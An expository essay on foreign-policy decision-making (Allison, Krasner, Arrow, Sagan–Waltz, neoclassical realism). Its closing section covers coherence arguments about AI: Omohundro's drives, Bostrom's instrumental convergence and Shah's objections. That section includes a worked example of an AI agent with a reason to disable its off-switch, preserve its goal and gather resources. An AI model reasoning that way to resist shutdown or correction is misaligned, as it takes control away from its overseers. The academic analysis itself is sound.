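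Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Soviet leadership, had already told Khrushchev that there was no good place in Cuba to hide the launchers, according to a HistoryNet review of Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. Khrushchev eventually told him to stop talking about it. Routine and silence among the officers explain why nobody corrected the plan during the summer, but the plan itself was a gamble by Khrushchev, who knew the main argument against it.

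### Presidential authority and the critics

Kennedy's choice of a blockade is a harder test of the bureaucratic politics model, because he was giving the matter nearly all his time. He and most of the ExCom at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force worked from an existing plan for a much larger attack, of some 500 sorties. Its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would promise no more than 90 per cent success. Closer study in the second week showed that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. On Allison's account, the classification of the missiles as mobile had helped to eliminate the air strike, which was Kennedy's preferred option.

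Krasner doubts that the label mattered much. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds. The president had also learned to distrust military estimates when the Bay of Pigs invasion failed the year before. And a blockade left him free to order an air strike later. Krasner also disputes the idea that officials' views follow from their posts. The secretary of defense was one of the most cautious people in the room, and Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, another influential adviser, were loyal to the president rather than to any department. The president had ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy, and Krasner thinks a different man could have chosen differently.

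Krasner's broader argument is that the president has authority over the bureaucracy. He appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice he hears, and can overrule them all, as Kennedy did on 27 October when he vetoed an ExCom decision to bomb an anti-aircraft base that had shot down a U-2. Krasner argues that bureaucracies make policy on their own only where the president is not paying attention, and that the president's values determine what he attends to. Blaming bureaucracies for a war such as Vietnam therefore excuses the people whom voters could hold responsible. In a 1973 critique, Robert Art agreed that the bureaucratic approach underrated the president. He added that it gave too little weight to domestic politics and to the assumptions about the world that a generation of policymakers shares.

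Krasner's claim about attention is hard to test, because he can attribute any case of bureaucratic influence to presidential inattention. The claim also leaves room for a good deal of such influence, since a president can attend closely to only a few matters at once. Krasner openly accepts that bureaucracies influence how policy is carried out. During the blockade, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know that it had met any Soviet vessels. Krasner also accepts Allison's suggestion that the Navy failed to move the blockade line closer to Cuba as Kennedy had ordered. This second example is weaker, because Allison inferred it from when and where a boarding party stopped one ship.

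Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. Allison's rational actor chooses among options as if their consequences were fixed, whereas Kennedy faced an opponent who was also choosing and trying to guess what Kennedy would do. Analysing that interaction requires game theory. They also denied that simple routines must produce simple behaviour. An organization with only ten routines, each of which can be on or off, has 1,024 possible combinations, so its behaviour may be hard to predict even if every part is rigid. They criticized the bureaucratic politics model for having too many ingredients to yield clear predictions and for paying too little attention to hierarchy.

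The 1999 edition addressed some of these points. Allison and Zelikow added game theory to the rational actor model and described how organizations expand what leaders can do before they constrain it. But Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the new edition does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

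### How rational ministries can make an inconsistent government

Allison's evidence concerns the messiness of real governments, but a government could be inconsistent even if its ministries were perfectly rational, well informed and honest with one another. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three ministries must choose between a blockade (A), an air strike (B) and negotiation (C), and rank them like this:

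| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | A | B | C |
| Defence | B | C | A |
| Finance | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. The defence ministry, for example, may want to strike hard or not at all, because a blockade would give the enemy time to prepare. But when the cabinet votes on the options in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences are circular, as the tenant's were with the three flats, and an agent with such preferences is open to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss.

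The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The rule should satisfy the following conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank those two options.
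- The group's ranking is complete and never runs in a circle.
- No single member's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule satisfies all of these conditions. A government that wants a consistent ranking in every case has to give up one of the others.

A government with a dominant leader does not meet the last condition, that no one person's ranking decides the group's. If Krasner is right about the president's authority, the American government ranks its options consistently on the matters the president attends to because it adopts his ranking, whatever his advisers prefer. The government's ranking stays consistent only as long as the leader's own preferences are consistent and the same leader stays in office.

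An agenda rule is another way to end the voting. If the cabinet first votes on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. If each ministry votes for the option it prefers, the option held back from the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. The cabinet reaches a single decision, but its preferences are still circular. A new chairman with a different agenda could move the cabinet from an air strike to a blockade although no minister had changed his mind, and a foreign intelligence service might conclude that the country had changed its aims.

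The circle would also disappear if the defence ministry ranked the blockade second, as a step towards force, because the blockade would then beat both of the other options. More generally, majority preferences cannot form a circle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a single scale, such as from mild to forceful, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from his favourite. Even without these limits on preferences, circles are uncommon in a case this small. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways between them, and only 12 of these, or one in eighteen, produce a circle.

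If all three ministries prefer arming to staying unarmed, a vote between those two options will still favor arming. Division likewise made no difference when the army and the treasury both preferred war.

### Nuclear deterrence and the Sagan–Waltz debate

The exchange between Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan, published in 1995 as *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much can depend on a single component of unity. Waltz held that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. A government that attacks a nuclear power may lose its cities, and he thought even a modest chance of this was enough to frighten almost any leader. He argued that deterrence rests on this fear and doesn't require elaborate calculation.

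This argument assumes much less unity than Mearsheimer's account of states pursuing power. Leaders must want to survive and see that an attack could destroy them, but they do not need to rank their lesser aims consistently or plan decades ahead. The argument does assume that they control the weapons, which Sagan disputed. He argued that stable deterrence requires forces that can survive a first strike and are not prone to accidental or unauthorized use, and that the routines and narrow interests of military organizations can keep forces from meeting either requirement. Military officers might also push for a preventive war before a rival's weapons were ready.

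Sagan's evidence on accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) includes two cases from the missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, a U-2 on a mission near the North Pole strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American jets armed with nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Blanton cites these missiles as an example of deployments that were standard procedure but mostly unknown to the highest officials. Sagan observed that little except the pilots' discipline kept them from firing the missiles.

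The other case began two nights earlier, when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors into the air. The pilots believed that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them before they took off. The intruder at Duluth was probably a bear. No leader's intentions played any part in this, and the alarm that nearly launched the planes was itself a safety measure. (Some researchers distinguish accidents from mistaken aims in much the same way when they study the errors of AI models.)

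Waltz replied that none of these accidents had led to a nuclear war. He argued that people who handle nuclear weapons know what they can do and take care accordingly, and that new nuclear states would have small arsenals, which are easier to guard than the huge American and Soviet ones. The Volk Field case partly supports him, since a frightened officer stopped the planes. But fifty years without a nuclear war is consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would still have been about 60 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it would have been only 8 per cent, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high.

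A case that has since emerged from the Soviet archives is harder for Waltz to explain. Pliyev's forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, with no technical device to stop the troops from firing them. On 26 October he moved some of the warheads closer to their missiles on his own authority, and his superiors had to remind him to wait for orders from Moscow. Many senior officials in Washington had favoured an air strike followed by an invasion, and fear of these weapons could not restrain them because the Americans did not know until late in the crisis that Pliyev had them.

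## Neoclassical realism: how domestic division changes the response to threats

Outside pressure can shape what a government does even when its officials quarrel. By 1900 Britain was losing ground to the United States and Germany, and its ministers had to respond, however badly their departments got on. Some realists therefore still treat the distribution of power among states as a cause of foreign policy, but study how conditions inside a state change the effect of that distribution. Rose (1998) gave this approach its name in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, a review of five books.

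### Rose's transmission belt

Rose argues that a country's relative material power is the main influence on its foreign policy. Over the long run, it limits how much the country attempts abroad, so rising states seek more influence and declining ones eventually cut back. But there is no perfect "transmission belt" between power and policy, because leaders act on the balance of power as they perceive it and can use only the resources their government manages to extract from society.

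Neoclassical realism differs from Mearsheimer's theory, in which states in similar positions behave alike even if they differ internally. It also differs from theories that explain foreign policy mainly by domestic causes such as ideology or party politics. Rose thinks both kinds of theory fail too often, because states in similar positions often act differently, and so do states with similar domestic systems.

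The British case comes from the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, whose work Rose treats as a forerunner of the approach. Friedberg found that separate departments assessed separate parts of Britain's decline, and that officials often relied on simple numerical indicators because these were familiar. The resulting policies ignored or covered up some serious weaknesses, and sometimes solved one problem by creating another, perhaps more dangerous one.

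A state with one undisputed ruler can also misperceive other states' power. In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), one of the books Rose reviewed, Randall Schweller argues that Stalin overrated France and Britain in 1939. Stalin expected them to fight Germany to exhaustion, so he made a pact with Hitler instead of balancing against him. France fell the next year. Soviet policy was unified and planned, but it rested on a bad estimate of French and British strength.

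After the Civil War the United States became perhaps the richest country in the world, yet for decades it rejected most opportunities to expand its influence. Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) argues that this was because a weak federal government could not get men or money from the states or from society. Zakaria distinguishes national power, all the resources a country has, from state power, the part its government can use. If a country with resources of 100 can extract 5 per cent of them, and a country with resources of 50 can extract 20 per cent, the poorer country has twice as much to spend on foreign policy.

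In their introduction to *Neoclassical Realism, the State, and Foreign Policy*, a 2009 volume that tried to systematize the approach, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman call anarchy a permissive condition, meaning that it makes conflict possible but leaves states considerable latitude in the short run. They contend that any American administration would have attacked the Taliban after 11 September 2001, but that the invasion of Iraq also depended on the president's dominance in security policy, neoconservative advisers and a tradition of promoting democracy. They add that leaders who keep ignoring outside pressure over a longer period put their state's survival at risk.

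Neoclassical realists thus keep the structural cause but drop the assumption that all states respond to it in the same way. They treat unity as something that varies between states and that historians can investigate.

### Schweller's theory of underbalancing

Schweller's theory of underbalancing is the best-developed account of how disunity weakens a state's response to threats. Waltz expected threatened states to balance, by arming or finding allies. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) says states underbalance when they fail to recognize a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". He argues that realists' predictions about balancing assume coherent states, and that fragmented states are the least likely to balance as predicted.

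He explains the failure by four domestic conditions:

| Condition | What it means | How its absence hinders balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Leaders agree about the danger and the remedy | They argue over whether to act, how, and at what cost |
| Elite cohesion | Leaders are not split into lasting factions | Factions block one another, and some may even side with the enemy |
| Social cohesion | The population regards itself as one group | People will not make sacrifices together, and war may bring surrender or civil war |
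| A secure government | Rulers do not fear being overthrown | They dare not demand money and soldiers from a public that distrusts them |

In *Unanswered Threats*, the 2006 book that developed the article, Schweller derives five causal schemes from these conditions, based on the idea that a state needs both the will and the ability to balance. A government that wants to arm but fears its own population will probably arm too little. A popular and secure government may also do nothing if its leaders cannot agree on which neighbour is the enemy. Leaders who do agree can still choose appeasement.

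Interwar Britain illustrates this last possibility. According to a review of the book on the website E-International Relations, Schweller argues that British leaders put social and political stability at home ahead of security abroad. After the Depression the public wanted social spending and would not accept a large military budget. The government strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences but avoided new alliances on the continent. When leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat, some wanted a more active form of appeasement, while others supported Winston Churchill's call for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

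It is hard to say how much of this was due to division. Britain also had to worry about Italy and Japan, and a unified government with the same budget might have chosen to delay a confrontation. Anyone who calls the response inadequate has to estimate what a unified Britain would have done.

France in the 1930s fits the theory better because all four conditions were missing. Class and ideology divided the country, and its governments were unstable. Schweller sorts French leaders into three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was posturing, realists thought only the threat of war would stop him, and pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but would sacrifice Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West. If no camp had a majority, most leaders could have recognized the danger while most opposed confronting it. France combined balancing with appeasement and attempts to leave other states to confront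 Germany.

Schweller also compares France before and after 1898. Between 1877 and 1898, the country was divided between royalists and republicans, supporters and critics of the Church, and advocates and opponents of colonies. Many republicans resisted military spending because they feared that a stronger army would help the Church and the royalists regain power. After 1898 those two groups lost influence, the economy grew quickly, and France balanced against Germany more effectively. The comparison is useful because the country and its main rival stayed the same while its internal divisions changed.

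However, France concluded its military alliance with Russia, its most important move against Germany in the whole period, between 1892 and 1894, when it was supposedly too divided to balance. The alliance may have been possible because a few ministers and generals could negotiate a secret convention, whereas enlarging the army required money from parliament. If so, domestic division obstructs balancing that needs many people's consent but may hardly affect other kinds.

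Schweller's remaining case is the War of the Triple Alliance. Brazil and Argentina had far more people and resources than Paraguay but prepared so poorly that Paraguay attacked both. They formed an alliance with Uruguay in 1865 and eventually won. The E-IR reviewer thinks he should have concentrated on Brazil and Argentina, since Paraguay was trying to expand rather than balance. The case does suggest that a state's disunity can lead to a war it never sought by tempting another state to attack.

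Schweller's strictest definition counts a case as underbalancing only if the aggressor could not be appeased and the state's own efforts were essential to stopping it. This sensibly excludes a small country that leaves the work to a capable ally. But governments rarely know at the time whether a rival can be appeased. E-IR's *Review*, a second review of the book, says that disruptive states are generally easy to see with hindsight, and historians also use hindsight to select the cases.

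### Logrolling and overexpansion

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) starts from similar divisions but explains the opposite mistake, overexpansion, in which a great power expands so far that it provokes an overwhelming coalition against itself. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), who are critical of the book, summarize its explanation. Small, well-organized groups profit from expansion while the wider public pays for it. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so they support one another's projects, a practice called logrolling. They also spread strategic ideas that make expansion look necessary, such as the belief that one more conquest will make the country safe.

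Germany before 1914 is the standard example. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The army wanted plans for a rapid offensive, which frightened Germany's neighbors. Each group was willing to accept the others' projects in order to get its own, and together the projects made Germany more enemies than any one of them would have.

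This can happen among groups that calculate correctly. In a simple example, shipbuilders want a fleet, a trading company wants a colony, and the army wants a border province. Each project is worth 10 to its sponsor but imposes a burden of 18 on the country in taxes and foreign hostility. Each of the three groups bears 3 of that burden, and the rest of the population bears 9. Any group can veto any project.

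| What the state does | Sponsor or sponsors | Groups without a project | Rest of the population | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| One project | +7 | −3 each | −9 | −8 |
| All three projects | +1 each | – | −27 | −24 |

Each group's first choice is its own project alone, but the other two would veto that. All three prefer the full package to nothing, because each gains 1 from it. They therefore approve three times as much expansion as any of them wanted, and the country loses 24.

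The result gets worse if the three projects together drive foreign powers into a coalition. Suppose this adds 12 to the total cost, of which each group bears 2. Each group now has a net loss of 1 and would have done better if none had started. Yet a group that gave up its project alone would lose 10 and save at most 5. Unless all three can agree to stop together, they will continue with a policy that each regrets.

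In this state, the coalition makes a decision and carries it out. Its members have stable aims and plan by considering consequences, but no one weighs all the drawbacks of the package against all its benefits. A foreign observer who saw the fleet, the colony and the province might well infer a single plan for domination.

### Predicting the direction of the error

The same three groups with the same vetoes can also underbalance. Suppose a foreign threat makes a defence programme worth 30 to the country, with 5 going to each group and 15 to everyone else. The programme costs 18, divided as before, so each group gains 2 and all should approve. But if the trading company expects a bigger army to strengthen its enemies at home, and counts this as a loss of 4, it would lose 2 overall and veto the programme, even though the country as a whole would still have gained 8.

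To predict whether a divided state will do too much or too little, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether its groups can satisfy each other. German landowners could accept a fleet and industrialists could accept a grain tariff, so they could make a deal. Many French republicans in the 1880s thought a stronger army would endanger the republic itself, and it was hard to compensate them for that risk. A state is likely to overexpand when its groups have compatible projects and the public pays most of the cost, and it is likely not to act when its groups fear one another more than the foreign enemy, at least where action requires their consent.

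The two errors can also occur together. Thomas Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* (1996), another of the books that Rose reviewed, argues that Harry Truman in 1947 and Mao Zedong in 1958 both wanted to mobilize their countries in response to shifts in the balance of power, but could not easily persuade their publics to support this. Each used conflict between America and China, which neither needed for its own sake, to win that support. In Zakaria's account, difficulty in extracting resources kept a government cautious abroad, whereas in Christensen's a similar difficulty led to hostility towards the wrong country.

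Snyder offers one indicator that an observer could check in advance, the timing of a country's industrialization. Countries that industrialized late and fast, such as Germany and Japan, tended to develop concentrated interests that could form such coalitions. Nobody can adjust this indicator after a war to fit the result. But it hardly changes over time, so by itself it cannot explain why German policy was more cautious under Bismarck in the 1880s than after 1900.

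Schweller's four conditions do change, but they are harder to measure fairly. A historian who knows that France collapsed in 1940 can easily find signs of division in the 1930s, but could also find plenty of quarrels in a country that won. A better test would give researchers only the documents available before a crisis. They would record who could veto spending, which projects each faction wanted, which of these the other factions could tolerate, and who would pay. They would then predict inaction, balancing or overexpansion before learning what happened. The sample would have to include divided states that balanced successfully and united states that failed to.

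### Whether neoclassical realism is still realism

Legro and Moravcsik object that theories of this kind have given up what made realism distinctive. They define realism by three core assumptions: states are rational, unitary actors in anarchy; states have fixed, conflicting preferences; and the outcome of their bargaining depends on who controls more material resources. Under these assumptions, two states in similar situations should extract about the same proportion of their resources.

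Zakaria's America breaks this last rule, because its government could extract fewer resources than its situation called for. Legro and Moravcsik complain that he has no general theory of why this ability rises or falls. He cites technology, institutions, parties, culture and race, among other influences, so almost any result would fit his account. They think Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* reverses realism, since it explains Germany's rise as a military power in the 1930s by Hitler's aims rather than explaining his aims by Germany's power. In their view, Snyder's coalitions belong to liberal theory, which explains foreign policy by the interests of groups within society. Zakaria had himself accused realists like Snyder of relying entirely on domestic politics for their explanations.

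They point out that nearly all the rival schools also treat states as rational and unitary once each state has formed its preferences, so they do not consider unity distinctive of realism. They allow for miscalculation if the mistakes are random, but say that other theories may apply if the mistakes are systematic. Underbalancing as Schweller describes it is systematic, since fragmented states err in the same direction for the same reasons. It therefore falls outside realism by this standard, even if his account is correct.

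Kevin Narizny renewed the criticism in a 2017 article. *Forum* (Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues, 2020), a collection of replies and proposals by self-identified neoclassical realists, reports his argument that the approach departs from the realist paradigm and cannot supply coherent, testable explanations. Narizny also expected its followers' disagreements about the role of domestic politics to cause endless debate. The forum's introduction gives this worry some support, since it lists regime type, public opinion, the media, culture, identity and beliefs among the intervening variables that scholars have used.

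Some defenders reply that a better explanation matters more than a pure paradigm. Gustav Meibauer, who wrote the introduction, also doubts that concepts can "belong" to one school and says that disagreement among scholars need not prevent progress. These are fair answers to a dispute about labels, but they do not address the complaint that a theory with enough domestic variables can accommodate any result.

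Linde Desmaele's contribution to the forum goes further towards answering it. She argues that competition leads states to copy practices that have worked elsewhere, but that they add these practices to their existing institutions. Officials then defend the resulting arrangements for their own reasons, such as keeping their jobs. Outside pressure thus partly shapes domestic institutions, which in turn affect how the state responds to the next threat. States that fail to adapt fall behind, so the international structure can remain the more basic cause. On this view, past success may even make a great power decline, because it becomes convinced of its own superiority and stops learning from others.

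Desmaele's argument shows that a theorist can include domestic politics without contradicting realism. It doesn't establish how long a badly organized state can survive or which of its institutions will resist change, so an analyst still has to look inside the state to predict its policy. Someone who knew only the balance of power in 1900 could have expected Britain to reduce its commitments eventually, but could not have predicted which ones or whether it would act in time.

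## From consistent preferences to power-seeking: the coherence arguments

Neoclassical realists concluded that they had to study a state's internal workings to predict its policy. Nobody can examine the internal workings of an AI system that does not exist yet, but Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable system would end up with consistent preferences whatever its design, because inconsistent preferences would lead it to waste resources.

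The argument has two steps. The first is that a very capable agent will be coherent, meaning that its preferences follow certain rules of consistency, because an agent that breaks these rules will accept losses it could have avoided. The second is that a coherent agent with almost any goal will find it useful to keep running, keep its goal and gather resources.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected goal-seeking systems to study their own workings and improve themselves. In doing so, they would clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, which they would then protect from modification. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

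### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the rules of consistency in the 1940s. In the table, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B means that it likes A more. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) |
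| Transitivity | Its comparisons line up in a single order | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which is better | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | No option is so good or so bad that tiny chances of it outweigh everything else | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C, for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

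Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, an agent might prefer a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can assign the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that at some probability the agent will be indifferent between the bicycle and a chance of the car. If that probability is 30 per cent, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. The independence axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of the bicycle and a 15 per cent chance of the car.

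The theorem does not show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent loses anything by violating them. Inferring coherence from capability therefore requires a separate argument that violations leave an agent worse off. The utility function can assign any number to any outcome, and the agent need only behave as if it had such a function.

### What inconsistency costs

The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units.

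| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 97 |

The agent approves of every trade, yet after one round it has the same A and three fewer units, and after 33 rounds it has one unit left. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here refusing to trade, would have left the agent strictly better off. He also repeats an example of Omohundro's in which no trader exploits the agent. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between them.

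The money pump shows only that an agent with circular strict preferences can lose money. Yudkowsky needs other cases for the other axioms, and for independence he adapts the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

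To show how these preferences could lose someone money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option and a coin toss that decides whether the person plays. Before the toss, the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the game goes ahead, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move it back. This money pump works only on people who don't look ahead, because anyone who foresaw the second payment could leave the switch alone.

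Yudkowsky says in a footnote that none of his demonstrations is a proof, and describes them as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that people could not spot the remaining inconsistencies of a machine much more intelligent than they are, and so might reasonably model it as coherent. This argument concerns only what people could detect, and a machine with inconsistencies too subtle for us to find might still act on them in circumstances we had not tested.

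*AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique of Omohundro, objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. It adds that real agents can be only approximately rational, as Omohundro himself recognized.

Bostrom (2012) raises a similar doubt in *The Superintelligent Will*, although he is one of the two writers who did most to develop the second link. He discusses Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 60 per cent chance of not landing heads. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 otherwise, so it spends $1.20 to get $1. Bostrom thinks this gives agents no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs, because an agent that expects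 to meet no clever bookmakers, or simply never bets, has little to lose.

The same reasoning applies to preferences. If an agent expects to lose 3 units a year through circular trades but would have to spend 5 a year to find and correct its inconsistencies, it does better to stay inconsistent. How coherent a capable agent becomes thus depends on how much it loses by being incoherent in its environment, which may be a lot in financial trading and almost nothing elsewhere.

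### From a goal to survival and resources

Bostrom's version of the second link hardly relies on the axioms. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and he thinks almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. He supports his instrumental convergence thesis by considering each useful means separately.

His argument for self-preservation begins with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Suppose it wants a certain bridge to be standing in ten years. The chance of this is 80 per cent if the agent keeps running and 30 per cent if someone switches it off, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will. If a standing bridge is worth 1 and anything else 0, the agent's expected utility is

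0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

Disabling the switch would raise this by 0.05, to 0.8, so the agent has a reason to do it if the drawbacks are smaller than that gain. The agent has a reason to survive only because it looks after the bridge. If others could do that equally well, it would have no such reason, since the chance would be 0.8 either way. The reason would also disappear if the agent cared only about the next minute or gave enough weight to letting people switch it off.

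An agent that wants the bridge also has a reason to keep wanting it, because a successor with other aims might let the bridge fall down. For software agents, Bostrom considers preserving the goal more fundamental than survival, because a copy with the same goal can do the work. But he lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others could trust its promises, or drop part of a complicated goal that takes a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter. The argument thus partly derives stable aims, because an agent that now cares about the future has a reason to preserve its present aims.

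An agent with a modest goal may still want more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count. If it starts with a 1 per cent chance of error and each check cuts the remaining chance by nine-tenths, the first check lowers it by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking as long as doing so has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

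The last condition is hard to meet, and Bostrom expects unlimited acquisition mainly from a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent that can't easily collect and use resources may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and one with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken the available resources. He says strategic considerations among such agents complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

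In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines the thesis using decision theory. He considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we don't know, and treats those desires as randomly selected. He finds that instrumental rationality biases Sia towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom also holds, towards preserving its desires. But a bias only makes a choice more likely than it would otherwise be, so a forecaster who expects catastrophe by default needs to know how large the bias is.

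### Shah's objection: any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence by itself could not support any of these predictions, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. His construction starts from an agent's policy, the complete rule that determines what it will do after each possible history of the world. It then assigns utilities as follows:

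U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step. U gives it one point per twitch, so it scores 3 over three steps, while a robot that stayed still for even one step would score at most 2. The twitching robot therefore maximizes U, although it has no purpose that anyone would recognize.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's actions can affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot would break down after three steps, but could last for ten if it spent the first one recharging. Recharging would lose it one point at the start, but it would finish with 9 points rather than 3. We can remove this incentive by scoring whole histories, giving 1 to a history in which every action follows the policy and 0 to any other. The robot that twitches for three steps and breaks down then gets the highest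 possible score.

Shah distinguishes this robot from one that tries to cause as much twitching as it can. The second robot would have reasons to guard its power supply and stop people from switching it off, while the first would do neither. Both maximize a utility function, so we can't tell from that fact alone which of them is dangerous.

The construction also undermines the money pump argument. An agent that pays three units to get back to A can have a utility function that ranks this history above every other. By that standard it has lost nothing, and calling its behaviour self-defeating assumes that it cared about ending up with more money.

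Shah also makes the point by imagining an AI that can predict everything with certainty. The independence and continuity axioms concern lotteries, so they would not constrain this AI's preferences, and the theorem would show little more than that those preferences are not circular. It would be strange if having non-circular preferences were enough to make an AI seize power. But certainty should not make a dangerous AI safe either, so the danger must come from what the AI wants.

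Making a language model coherent does little to determine its aims, as a recent training proposal illustrates. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends using the axioms of decision theory as a training signal to make a model more internally consistent. If training eliminated every violation of the axioms, the model's choices would be rational by the chosen standard, but, as the paper explains, developers would not have specified which utility function it should have. The paper warns that the resulting probabilities and utilities "could be terrible", so developers would still need other training signals.

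### Replies to Shah

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it was always about agents with goals in the world. Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world. On this reading, Yudkowsky claims only that if an agent cares about outcomes and is good at getting the ones it wants, its choices will look like expected utility maximization.

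Shah accepts the conditional claim and thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He objects that many readers believed the mathematics had shown that an intelligent system must have goals, when that conclusion needs support from elsewhere. Some defenders say that training provides this support, because a process that grades results will penalize a system for repeatedly returning to where it started, whatever histories it might have preferred. This argument is reasonable for systems trained on task outcomes, but it would need evidence about the effects of training.

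Another reply is that utility maximization does rule out some behavior once we specify what counts as a resource and what the agent would do in other circumstances. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one patient and declines a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, no single price per life explains both decisions. He could have saved more people by spending the money on the dialysis machine instead. This criticism applies even if he has no price in mind.

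Economists can test for consistency of this kind without knowing the agent's utility function. By a theorem of Sydney Afriat's, which *Revealed Rationality* uses for language models, choices from a set of budgets fit utility maximization if and only if they satisfy a condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A shopper with $5 can violate it in two purchases:

| Prices | Buys for $5 | Could have bought for $4 |
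|---|---|---|
| Apple $1, orange $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | 2 apples, 1 orange |
| Apple $2, orange $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | 1 apple, 2 oranges |

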